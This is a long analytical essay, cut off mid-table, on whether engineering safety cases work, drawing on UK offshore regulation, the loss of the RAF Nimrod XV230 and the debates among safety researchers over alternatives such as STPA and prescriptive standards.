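The regulator also has to enforce promised improvements later. In 1996, Baily reported that companies, which were trying to cut costs, were reconsidering some of the measures they had promised and proposing alternatives. HSE's inspectors had to judge these proposals and check on the remaining work. Many of the consultants who had helped write the safety cases had left, and Baily warned that offshore practices could easily drift from what the accepted safety cases described.

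### From 17 regulations to 41

In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the regime's benefits and drawbacks. It found good support for the claim that safety cases improve the identification and control of hazards, according to extracts in Wilkinson's review of *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Before safety cases, no one had examined some companies' operations so systematically. Vectra found mixed views on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that they were worth the cost. The benefits are mostly perceived ones, though, and companies that have spent millions on safety cases may well be biased towards seeing them.

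After the Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the European Union adopted a directive on offshore safety, largely modelled on the British regime. Britain then had to rewrite its regulations to match. Thompson and Taylor, who work for the consultancy ERM in Aberdeen, count 17 regulations in the 1992 version and 41 in the 2015 version. The number of schedules, which specify much of what a safety case must contain, rose from 8 to 14, even though the regime was meant to set goals.

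Some offshore safety cases reportedly run to 800 to 1,000 pages, partly because they must contain everything needed to judge whether the operator meets the regulations. The regulator's specialists in subjects from diving to corrosion each assess their own area, and the regulator has published nearly 20 templates and guides for them. A specialist in pressure systems might want to see the alarm settings, the size of each relief valve and the calculations behind it. The safety case must also cover room temperature, windows and washbasins, which matter to the people on board but have little to do with explosions.

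Thompson and Taylor want to improve safety cases, not abolish them. They say that the regime originally challenged companies to show that their design and operations were safe, but that many people now see it as box-ticking. Their proposals include a shorter version for the workforce and more references to searchable databases, where specialists can find the details. Though consultants themselves, they even ask whether safety cases mainly keep consultants "busy in well-paid jobs". They argue from experience, and offer no data to show that longer safety cases made installations more dangerous or that shorter ones would make them safer.

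### The 2020 official review

The law required a review of the 2015 regulations within five years. Burger (2019), in *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)*, collected the evidence for HSE. One of the questions was whether the risk of major accidents had fallen. To answer it, HSE asked people whether they agreed that a safety case is "the most effective way" to manage major hazards offshore:

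| Group | Agreed | Answered the question |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and trade bodies | 20 | 21 |
| Safety representatives | 12 | 14 |
| HSE inspectors | 13 | 14 |

Burger concluded that the regime had achieved its objective and was still "fit for purpose". The survey answers show that people who work with safety cases support them, but they can't show whether risk fell. The answers may also favour the regime because trade associations passed the survey on to their members, HSE was reviewing a regime that it runs, and companies that had paid for safety cases for 25 years had little experience of any alternative.

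The only person who disagreed said that the whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". Burger gave this view little weight because nobody else had expressed it in answer to that question. But a safety representative called safety cases "almost impenetrable", and people at the review's own workshops said that some exceeded 1,000 pages and that the size put workers off reading them.

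Opinions of the 2015 changes were much less favourable. Eight of 21 companies and trade bodies disagreed that the changes had further improved the regime, six agreed and seven were neutral. Moving to the new rules cost companies about £43m for 320 installations, or roughly £134,000 per installation. In June 2020 the government formally recommended keeping the regulations (HSE, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, 2020).

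### Inspections and gas releases

HSE's inspectors have been less satisfied than its survey respondents. HSE's *Process safety leadership of offshore operators* (2025) reports that HSE warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating, and that companies responded by adopting principles for their leaders. HSE then inspected 13 operators to check whether they were following the principles. In a press release about the results, HSE (2025) credited the inspection programme with major safety improvements. If the inspections did lead to major improvements, accepted safety cases had evidently still left a lot to improve more than 25 years after the first ones.

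Much of the trouble is with old equipment, which a safety case may describe perfectly well but which somebody still has to maintain. The shortcomings that HSE (2025) lists include failure to comply with the safety case, "particularly in late life". HSE also told an industry committee in November 2025 that it was worried about the performance of offshore firefighting systems and had taken enforcement action. According to the minutes, *Offshore Major Accident Hazard Advisory Committee (OMAHAC)* (Wilson, 2025), the condition of equipment was behind 60% to 65% of that year's releases of oil and gas.

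These hydrocarbon releases are the best regular indicator of the danger of another Piper Alpha, because there are enough of them to count. HSE classifies each as minor, significant or major. The trade body Offshore Energies UK publishes provisional figures in *Quarterly HCR Stats 2024 Q4* (2025), *Quarterly HCR Stats 2025 Quarter 4* (2026) and *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026).

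| Period | Minor | Significant | Major | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 21 | 0 | 85 |
| 2024 | 65 | 27 | 0 | 92 |
| 2025 | 48 | 19 | 0 | 67 |
| January to March 2026 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 17 |

OEUK's *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025) reports no major releases in any year from 2020 to 2024. The major release in February 2026 was a leak of 500 kg of hydraulic oil on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Two weeks earlier, more than twice as much hydraulic oil had leaked from a production vessel, but HSE classified that release as minor, so the classification depends on more than the quantity.

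The fall in 2025 is encouraging, but one good year could be chance. The total also depends on the number of installations and the amount of oil and gas they handle. The figures don't separate the effect of safety cases from that of maintenance or inspection.

### Did accidents increase under safety cases?

Nancy Leveson, who is sceptical of safety cases, has written that some industries that adopted them, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". In a 2011 reply, revised in 2014, Wilkinson points out that she gives no source for this statement and says that the published North Sea data do not support it. He isn't neutral, since he helped develop the offshore regime at HSE in the 1990s and later designed Australia's offshore safety regulator.

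Wilkinson is right that Leveson's claim lacks support. It is also unclear what she was comparing the rates with. If she meant other industries, offshore oil could be more dangerous than aviation, for example, under any form of regulation, because its workers live on top of large quantities of flammable gas. If she meant the same industry before safety cases, the claim needs figures from before and after 1992.

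Wilkinson's data can't settle that either, because the HSE figures he cites start in the late 1990s, several years after the regime began, as he acknowledges. He also explains that ordinary injury statistics are no help, because a company can prevent many slips and falls without reducing the chance of an explosion.

The number of deaths is evidence that the British regime has not been a disaster. According to HSE figures reported by Oil and Gas Advancement, there were eight deaths in the ten years to 2014/15. The industry had about 34,000 full-time equivalent workers offshore at the end of that period. The count evidently excludes helicopter flights, because a crash in 2009 killed 16 people returning from a platform. Even so, the annual rate is far below the roughly 15 a year that the 1995 forecast would imply for the whole industry after the improvements. Most of the forecast deaths may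 have been from rare disasters that didn't happen.

The lack of another Piper Alpha is weaker evidence that safety cases work than it seems. If such a disaster would happen once every 20 years on average without safety cases, there would still be about a one in five chance of having none in the 33 years since 1993. The valves, the refuges and the decline of North Sea production would all improve those odds, even without safety cases. So the record doesn't support Leveson's claim that accidents became more frequent, but it doesn't establish that safety cases made them rarer either.

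### The people on board

Academic critics complain that the official evaluations neglect the position of the workforce. The 1995 evaluation surveyed workers, but mostly about what they knew and whether they felt safer, and workers who feel safer can still be afraid to report a fault. The survey found that few safety representatives regularly used any of their rights over the safety case except the right to read it. Almost one in five didn't know that managers had a legal duty to consult them. The 2020 review heard from only 17 safety representatives, and reached them through a body that also represents employers and regulators.

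Workers can challenge a safety case in ways that nobody else would think of. A safety case for Piper Alpha could have claimed that the fire pumps would start automatically, and the design documents would have supported that claim, but the crew knew that the pumps were sometimes switched to manual.

The 2015 regulations made confidential reporting of safety concerns a legal requirement. The safety representatives in Burger's survey welcomed this, but one said that workers who raised concerns "still get found out" and that the company doesn't ask them back. HSE's inspectors agreed that workers needed more protection.

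At the committee meeting in November 2025, the RMT union said that some outspoken safety representatives were no longer invited to meetings after asking questions, as Wilson records. The union also objected to agreements that link pay to safety performance, because workers may not report a problem if doing so would cost them money. Such agreements could reduce the number of reported incidents without making any platform safer.

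## The Nimrod safety case and the aircraft it failed to protect

RAF Nimrods circled over Piper Alpha during the 1988 fire to help coordinate the rescue. In 2006 a Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Unlike Piper Alpha, the Nimrod fleet had a safety case, finished about 18 months before the accident. It listed the danger of a fire at the hot-air pipe that ignited the fuel, and the Ministry of Defence had rated that risk "Tolerable".

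After a two-year investigation, Charles Haddon-Cave published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which gives an unusually detailed account of how people wrote, checked and accepted a bad safety case.

### Three design changes and a fire

On 2 September 2006, XV230 had just refuelled from a tanker aircraft when its crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke in another compartment. The aircraft lost cabin pressure within a minute. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw it explode. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, told an offshore industry conference that the crew could not have put the fire out because it had started low in the fuselage, where they couldn't reach it and no automatic system would suppress it.

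The danger came from three features that engineers had added about ten years apart:

- Around 1969, Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, which carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could restart engines in flight. According to SPE, the petroleum engineers' society, it ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a compartment next to a fuel tank.
- Around 1979, British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning unit that drew its air through the same duct, so the duct was now routinely hot throughout a flight.
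- Around 1989, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for refuelling in the air. During refuelling, an overfull tank could release fuel through a valve just ahead of the compartment.

Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed from this valve, run back along the outside of the fuselage, seeped in again and met a duct that could reach 400 degrees. His second candidate was a leaking fuel coupling inside the compartment. The RAF's own inquiry had thought the two equally likely, and the coroner's conclusion differed from Haddon-Cave's.

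In his speeches, Haddon-Cave calls the accident a pure technical failure, but the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the ministry set up afterwards, considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed. If so, the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and a mechanic checking each part against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Somebody had to consider the three features together, along with how crews used the aircraft, and a safety argument gives people a reason to do that.

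### Who wrote it, checked it and signed it

The safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems did the first two phases. It was the successor to the companies that had built and modified the Nimrod, so it was looking for faults in its predecessors' designs. The Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the ministry's group responsible for supporting the fleet, did the third phase. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

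According to the Review's executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work still to do, and 30% "Unclassified", with no level of risk assigned. Hazard H73, the risk of a fire involving the hot duct, was in both groups. For many of these hazards, BAE offered only a vague recommendation of further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.

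Anyone who read the reports could have found this out. QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of them, and had sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical meeting. The project team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, also signed without reading the reports carefully. Haddon-Cave later told nuclear engineers that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

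The project team then had to rate the risks BAE had left outstanding, and rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader, George Baber, later said that an explosion in that compartment should have been graded higher than "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action.

Haddon-Cave's report shows that the ministry's own team did the last phase of the safety case and misjudged the fatal hazard during it. BAE's poor work made this mistake easier to make. In his speeches, however, Haddon-Cave has said that the ministry outsourced the safety case entirely.

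### Errors that crews and mechanics would have noticed

The Military Aviation Authority lists several errors in the safety case. Anyone with some familiarity with the aircraft could have found most of them without special analysis.

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the compartment | The compartment had neither | Anyone who inspected it |
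| The cross-feed duct is in use only when engines start | It was routinely in use throughout flight | Air crews |
| Insulation keeps the surface of the duct cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing in others | Mechanics |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Mechanics |
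| No mention of fuel overflowing near the compartment | Fuel had overflowed during earlier refuelling and re-entered the fuselage | Anyone who reviewed past incidents |

The estimate for leaks should have looked odd even without specialist knowledge of the Nimrod. A leak every fortnight is about 26 a year. At the estimated rate of one leak per million flying hours, that would take 26 million flying hours a year, or nearly 3,000 aircraft in the air day and night. The estimate may have been for each coupling rather than the whole aircraft, which would make the discrepancy smaller, but the regulator still considers it far too optimistic.

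The false claim about fire suppression may have done the most harm, because a reader who believed it had less reason to think hard about how a fire could start in the compartment or what would happen next.

The people best placed to correct these claims worked at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, and had no part in writing the safety case. They could hardly have read it either, because the full version could be opened only on one computer terminal at a BAE site in Chadderton.

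### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave's main explanation is that everyone assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed.

Thirty years of service was evidence of the Nimrod's safety, but it was weaker than it seemed. The permanent refuelling equipment had been in place for only about half of that time, and the RAF had used the fleet much more heavily since the late 1990s, in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The early decades therefore gave little evidence of how an old Nimrod would cope with frequent refuelling over Afghanistan. There were also warnings in the fleet's history of fuel leaks and in the rupture of an air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished.

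The customer also had reasons to want the task finished. In the Review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave describes a logistics organisation under orders to cut its costs by 20% in five years while it supported two wars and reorganised itself repeatedly. Baber, whose job someone described as "awesome", said he sometimes felt "abandoned" by his superiors. An RAF review team had warned in 1998 that the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands threatened the fleet's safety, but officials dismissed the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave thinks these pressures partly explain the project team's failures but don't excuse them.

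*The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a page on a campaigner's website, disputes this history. It traces the failures to a policy of 1987 and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding audits that showed the airworthiness system deteriorating long before 1998. It also gives Baber some credit for commissioning a safety case, since he should have inherited one already under way. A companion page, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, complains that the officers Haddon-Cave named had no right of reply. Haddon-Cave did interview Baber, though being interviewed is different from having a chance to answer published criticism.

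If the campaigners are right, the cuts after 1998 explain less than Haddon-Cave thought, and he blamed some people for problems they had inherited. But this wouldn't make the safety case any better. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230*, a contractor accepts full responsibility for failings between 2001 and 2004, when BAE did its two phases.

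### Would a careful safety case have saved XV230?

Haddon-Cave was certain that a safety case prepared with "proper skill, care and attention" would have identified the fire risks, that the ministry would have dealt with them, and that XV230 would not have burned. For that to happen, somebody had to find the danger, rate it as serious, and get the ministry to act in time.

The first is very likely, because BAE had already listed a fire at the duct as a hazard. The overflow during refuelling was harder to foresee, although it had happened before. A team didn't strictly need to foresee it, because both routes for the fuel ended at the same hot duct, and making the duct safe would have dealt with both. But a team that concentrated on leaking couplings could have fixed those and left the more probable cause of the accident in place.

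If the authors had checked the claims about leaks, insulation and fire suppression, they would probably have struggled to defend a rating of "Tolerable".

The third is much less certain. The ministry had planned to retire this version of the Nimrod in 2006, so managers could have argued that an expensive modification was grossly disproportionate for the short time it had left. But there were cheaper options. After the accident, the ministry stopped refuelling Nimrods in the air and inspected their systems more thoroughly, according to a ministerial statement on WiredGov. It could have done both in 2005. Giving up refuelling meant shorter missions during a war, though, and the ministry accepted that only after the accident had killed 14 people.

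Even then, people disagreed about how far the risk had to be reduced. The coroner wanted the ministry to ground the fleet until it had made certain repairs. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner's view rested on a misunderstanding of "as low as reasonably practicable".

If each of the three steps had an 80% chance of success, all three would have succeeded only about half the time. The numbers are invented, but they show why "would have been avoided" is too strong. A careful safety case would very probably have revealed the danger and might well have saved the aircraft, though it might also have cost more. The consultancy fees alone for a second Nimrod safety case came to over £3 million, according to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*.

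Besides the safety case, the delay in replacing the Nimrod was another missed opportunity. Haddon-Cave points out that XV230 would probably have been out of service by September 2006 if the replacement had arrived on time.

### One bad safety case or a bad method?

Many of the people involved broke existing rules. The project team didn't follow its own safety management plan and failed to properly appoint an independent adviser to audit the safety case. QinetiQ signed the safety case in breach of the relevant regulations and standards. These failures suggest that people applied an adequate method badly.

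But Haddon-Cave found similar faults in a "significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, as the consultancy Aerossurance recounts in *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He called the whole regime "ineffective and wasteful". When a method goes wrong this often, blaming the people who used it isn't enough.

A defender of safety cases could reply that the Nimrod's was especially difficult to produce because the aircraft had entered service more than 30 years before BAE had to construct the argument. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose concerns Haddon-Cave shared, thought it counter-productive to "reverse engineer" the safety case that a system should have had from the beginning. For an old aircraft, they would concentrate on finding hazards and deciding where the existing controls were inadequate. The Nimrod is therefore poor evidence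 about safety cases that start with the design, although it is still relevant to the military's plentiful old equipment.

Pennington, a microbiologist who led the inquiry into a 2005 outbreak of E. coli in South Wales, offers a comparison from a butcher's shop. The outbreak infected 157 people, one of whom died. Food businesses write a plan that identifies hazards and the points at which to control them, rather than a safety case. The butcher's plan contained untrue statements and physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool. It omitted the processing of bought-in products, and mistakes in handling those caused the outbreak. Inspectors missed all of this. So the same failure can happen with a different kind of safety document if nobody compares it with what it describes.

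The danger predated the safety case. The duct had been there since about 1969, and nobody fixed the problem during the many years when the Nimrod had no safety case. The more serious charge against the safety case is that it gave people false confidence. Without it, the project team would at least have known that nobody had examined the fire risk properly.

### Risk cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to remind people that they were managing risk, not assuming safety. Each type of aircraft would have one concise risk case, owned by the regulator and used throughout the aircraft's life. The services would write it in-house, with a major role for mechanics and air crews. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *Nimrod Review*, welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

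The new name didn't last, and the Military Aviation Authority's manual calls the document an Air System Safety Case. This may not matter much, because the project team was already using the language of risk when it rated H73 "Tolerable", and that rating would have been just as wrong in a risk case. The recommendation to involve mechanics and air crews would probably have made more difference, since they could have corrected most of the errors in the table above.

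While the ministry is buying an aircraft, the official in charge of the programme, not the regulator, owns its safety case. Ownership then passes to the person accountable for the risks of flying it, usually a senior officer. This seems better than Haddon-Cave's proposal that the regulator own risk cases, because the regulator would then have to judge its own work, which fits badly with his principle that regulators should be independent.

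In a 2017 address to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" and said they were here to stay, but warned that they could become a "comfort blanket" for people who would rather not face a risk. He was wary of Goal Structuring Notation, having seen diagrams that were yards long. He warned that authors may let the answer drive the logic, because the claim at the top is that the system is safe. He also repeated McDermid and Kelly's advice to argue that "the risks are controlled", and to say where they are not. An author who follows that advice can report an unresolved hazard like H73 instead of having to explain it away.

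### Military aviation since 2010

The Military Aviation Authority began work on 1 April 2010 under an air marshal. Two years later, the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reported that the authority's rewritten regulations were more concise and easier to find. Engineers responsible for airworthiness could contact the regulator without going through their superiors. The regulator's auditors agreed with commanders on plans to fix problems and tracked the results. However, the regulator had been short of staff since its creation.

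The regulator also lacks the important power to release an aircraft into service. The minister left that decision with the heads of the Army, Navy and RAF, in a statement quoted in Blackburn's *Ministers should always be ultimately accountable*. The regulator can order specific action to keep aircraft safe, but the services that want to fly an aircraft still decide when it is ready.

In 2013, Haddon-Cave said the regulator was well on the way to becoming "world-class". But the regulator's own audits found that people poorly understood how to develop a safety case or what to use it for, especially when buying new aircraft. As a result, the services often had to restrict how they used an aircraft after it arrived. In 2016, Niteworks, a research partnership between the ministry, industry and universities, recommended that safety requirements influence what the ministry buys.

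The regulator accepted this, and its manual now describes a safety case that begins at the concept stage, when the programme must show that the aircraft could be operated safely throughout its life. By the full business case, the programme must show that its work on risk has influenced the design or the choice of aircraft. Further reports follow before test flying and before entry into service, and each of the four needs endorsement. The second report's requirement is a direct instruction that a safety case should affect engineering decisions. A programme could still satisfy it with a well-written paragraph, so its effect depends on assessors asking what actually changed.

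There is little direct evidence on whether aircraft became safer, and the evidence from one case is mixed. In 2016 the RAF grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after a routine inspection found serious problems with their wiring and cabin systems. Aerossurance cites reports that wiring under the floor had been producing sparks and that fire blankets on board were not fireproof. It asks how much progress the RAF had made since 2006, though it praises the response of a new team of engineers and safety advisers. An ageing fleet had again developed a serious fire risk. This time the RAF stopped flying before anyone was killed, but the inspection, not a safety case, revealed the danger.

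## Critics, rival methods and what studies have measured

Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "virtually worthless as a safety tool" (quoted in Hawkins), but wanted the military to keep writing safety cases. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to overlook the ways it could fail. Alan Wassyng and colleagues, who work on software certification, would rather have detailed standards for each kind of product than a new argument for each system.

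A safety case takes time that engineers could spend looking for hazards or meeting a good standard. To support either objection, critics need to show that the time would do more good there. The best-known studies provide only indirect evidence on this.

### Leveson on confirmation bias

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for a conclusion already held. A safety case seems almost designed to produce it, because the top claim is that the system is safe and every step below requires support. Leveson raised this problem in 2011 in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, and also complained that people used the term "safety case" in many different senses.

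An invented example shows how weak supporting evidence can be. Engineers at a chemical plant think there is a 50% chance that a relief valve could cope with the worst surge in pressure. They look for evidence that it could, and find a certificate from a routine test. An adequate valve would have a certificate 95% of the time, but an inadequate one would have one 80% of the time, because the routine test doesn't include rare surges. By Bayes' rule, the certificate raises the chance that the valve is adequate to only 54%, or 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80).

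Now suppose the engineers try to make the valve fail by simulating the worst surge. An adequate valve would still pass 95% of the time, but an inadequate one would pass only 10%. A pass raises the chance that the valve is adequate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%. A safety case diagram could show either piece of evidence as a box labelled "test results".

Leveson also objects that companies tend to write the argument after the design is fixed. Habli and colleagues reject the premise that safety cases only ever come at the end, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible worry. They are right that the method doesn't require a late start. But only three of the 17 companies in the Scandinavian interviews kept working on the safety case throughout development, so Leveson's description fits a lot of practice.

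A third complaint is that writing safety cases can take time away from making systems safe. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it so. Its example is the Nimrod accident, and it treats the use of safety cases as a major contributor, which is a harsher conclusion than Haddon-Cave's own.

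### Her alternative

Leveson would put the effort into hazard analysis. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, which can happen even when every component works as designed. It has four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they can give and what information they get back.
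3. For each command, ask when it would be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it at the wrong moment.
4. Work out how each of these dangerous situations could come about, and turn the answers into design requirements.

An automatic insulin pump, for example, endangers the patient if it commands its motor to deliver a dose when blood sugar is already falling fast. A broken sensor could cause this, but it can also happen when every part of the pump works correctly. If the patient injects some insulin by hand before lunch, the pump has no record of the injection, so it delivers a full dose as well when it detects high blood sugar after the meal. An analyst who only asked which components could break would miss this, while one who asked what information the pump needs would probably specify a way for patients to enter their injections.

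The Military Aviation Authority thinks this kind of accident may have destroyed the Nimrod, where a valve and a duct could each have been working as intended. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that safety engineering in general should adopt the systems approach behind STPA.

STPA and safety cases are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Wilson and colleagues asked questions like those in STPA's third step about each data flow in their car brake, and put the answers directly into a safety argument. After an STPA analysis, someone must also still decide whether the system may operate. If the analysts have listed 200 dangerous situations and the designers have dealt with 190, a manager will want reasons for that decision, and a written account of them would look a lot like a safety case.

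STPA also does not remove the incentives that produce paperwork. An analyst under pressure can leave a controller out of the diagram or stop looking after the easy cases. Its advantage is that each question directs the analyst, even a bored one, to look for a way the system could cause harm.

### The submarine safety programme

Leveson cites SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, as an example of good safety engineering. The Navy created it after the submarine *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. SUBSAFE deliberately covers only keeping the sea out of the hull and getting the submarine back to the surface if water comes in.

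Within that scope, shipyards must show that their work meets the Navy's requirements with "objective quality evidence", meaning facts that others can verify from observations, measurements or tests. A separate technical authority decides what is acceptable, so the managers responsible for cost and schedule can't waive the requirements themselves. A third group audits the work. The Navy doesn't require a new written argument that a particular submarine is safe.

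Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost one at sea, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Like the before-and-after comparisons offshore, this one doesn't settle the question. Most of the 16 sank before 1945, when submarines were far more primitive, so better technology and training would have reduced the losses even without SUBSAFE.

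Wilkinson thinks the American submarine fleet is a poor comparison for offshore oil. One organisation runs the fleet, which has only a few classes of vessel. Offshore installations range from drilling rigs to floating production ships, many companies run them, and even platforms that look alike usually differ in their design and equipment. In his view, prescription is possible for the submarine fleet because its vessels vary so little.

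This explains why the US Navy can manage without safety cases, but submarines may still have a use for them. Brookes recounts in *Putting the Safety Case to Work* that the Royal Navy commissioned safety cases for nuclear submarines that were up to 30 years old. One of the main requirements was that the safety cases be as useful in practice as possible.

Australia will have to combine the two traditions because it is acquiring American Virginia-class submarines. Robb (2025), in *Perspective on the application of the Safety Case regime*, expects safety cases to play a critical role in showing owners, regulators and outside observers that the risks are under control. The US Navy will also want assurance that the submarines' operators maintain its strict practices. The design is long settled, so Australia's safety cases can do little to change it, but they could still influence how crews operate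 and maintain the submarines.

### Standards for one kind of product

In a 2010 workshop paper, Wassyng and colleagues asked whether there was a case against safety cases. According to Habli and colleagues, Wassyng's group also wants stronger review and inspection, of the kind found in civil engineering.

An assessor who has checked ten insulin pumps against one detailed standard knows what good evidence looks like and will notice if some is missing. If each manufacturer had invented its own argument, the assessor would have to follow ten lines of reasoning and might be swayed by the best-written one. A standard also lets a small company benefit from the experience of a whole industry, including accidents the company has never heard of.

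However, a standard contains an argument too, as John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*. The committee that writes a standard has to decide which evidence is enough, and in doing so it constructs something like a generic safety case for a whole class of systems. Usually nobody records this argument. Engineers can follow the standard without knowing the reasons behind it, but when they build something the committee didn't foresee, they can't tell which requirements still make sense and what is missing.

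Britain moved away from pure prescription for related reasons. Graydon and Holloway (2016) recount in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that a British committee observed in the 1970s that detailed rules encouraged people to comply without thinking. The rules also took so long to make that they were often out of date before or shortly after they took effect. Wilkinson adds that prescription shares Leveson's difficulty of proving that something is safe, because it in effect promises people that they will be safe if they follow the rules. He points out that Cullen recommended a mixture of rules and goals, which Britain and Australia have.

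In 2013 Hawkins, Habli, Kelly and McDermid, all at York, compared safety cases with the aviation industry's prescriptive guidelines, using a single example, the software for an aircraft's wheel brakes. They described how to gain assurance in the software under each approach. They concluded that the approaches complement each other, and that an explicit argument helps to explain what the evidence proves even when a company follows a prescriptive standard. The researchers had developed one of the two methods themselves, and they did not have separate teams build the system or count faults.

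The "McDermid Square", a rule of thumb from British defence guidance, plots how unfamiliar the problem is against how unfamiliar the solution is. The less familiar they are, the more extensive the argument and evidence should be, and the more independent the people checking them. On this view, a company building its twentieth conventional wheel brake should mostly follow the standard, while the first company to build an aircraft that taxis by itself has no adequate standard and needs to work out an argument. The rule seems reasonable, but Habli and colleagues present it as a theory for researchers to test.

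### Arguing that the system is unsafe

Supporters of safety cases propose countering confirmation bias more directly, by making engineers argue the other side. Hawkins's method does this with challenges at every level of the argument. *Assurance Case Guidance*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional group, has a chapter on avoiding bias.

Rushby and Robin Bloomfield go furthest, in an approach they call Assurance 2.0. They want the people who write a safety case to search systematically for reasons to doubt it and record how they resolved each one. The writers must either show by closer analysis that the doubt is mistaken or change the system or its safety case. They can also write a counterclaim, which states the opposite of a particular claim, and ask how well the evidence would fit it. For the relief valve, this would show that an inadequate valve would probably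 have a test certificate too. Or they can write a counter-case, a full argument that the system is unsafe.

The best practical evidence for this idea comes from BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for cars and other safety-critical products. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, reports that the company prepared safety cases in six different years between 2010 and 2016, and that they satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company instead asked engineers to argue that the operating system was unsafe. They raised many possible problems and ruled out most of them, but more than 20 were real problems that the earlier safety cases had missed.

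One of these involved checks on new code. A programmer who submits a change for review must also publish the results from an error-checking tool. In earlier years, the safety team asked whether programmers followed this rule, and both the programmers and a random audit indicated that they did. In 2018 the team asked, "can you think of any occasion when the process was not followed". Some programmers replied that when a reviewer sent code back for changes, its author didn't always publish new results with the next version. They had worried about this for some time, but it had never seemed serious enough to report.

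Other doubts led to changes in what the company did:

- Customers were supposed to receive regular bulletins about bugs that might affect safety. The team found that some had gone out late, and managers began to track the dates every quarter.
- Testers were injecting artificial faults into the operating system to see how it coped. The team couldn't show that these resembled the random errors that occur in service, so the testers made them more realistic.

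Hobbs adds that the same kind of questioning exposed faults in the software's design and implementation, though he doesn't describe them. QNX couldn't fix everything immediately, so it sent its certifier 13 requests that each admitted a problem and set out a plan to resolve it, although approval processes often discourage such candour.

The account comes from the company and has no comparison group, and any new way of asking questions might have uncovered problems that had built up over eight years. Hobbs acknowledges that ordinary audits could have found all the examples he gives. A better test would be whether the method keeps finding problems in later certifications, after people have become used to it.

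Wilkinson looks to the regulator to counter confirmation bias. He says that Britain and Australia emphasize rigorous outside challenge so much precisely because the people who write safety cases are biased, and that Leveson pays too little attention to this. He also thinks that their regulators have had better status and pay than American ones, at least in the past. A good regulator helps, but the QNX experience suggests that outside challenge isn't enough. Professional auditors had accepted the earlier safety cases. Programmers knew about the missing checks, but nobody had asked them in the right way.

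### Seven claims and how to test them

*Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, NASA, 2017) reviews whether safety cases work, using published literature and interviews in which people described their own experience. Its broader term, "assurance case", also covers arguments about security and other important properties. Many practitioners were positive, but Habli and colleagues point out that very little of the literature involved systematic measurement.

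The review extracted seven claims that people make for assurance cases. The right-hand column below suggests what could count against each one.

| Claim | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| They succeed where they are suitable | Hard to imagine, because supporters could call any failure an unsuitable use |
| They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone | Teams without one find just as many hazards |
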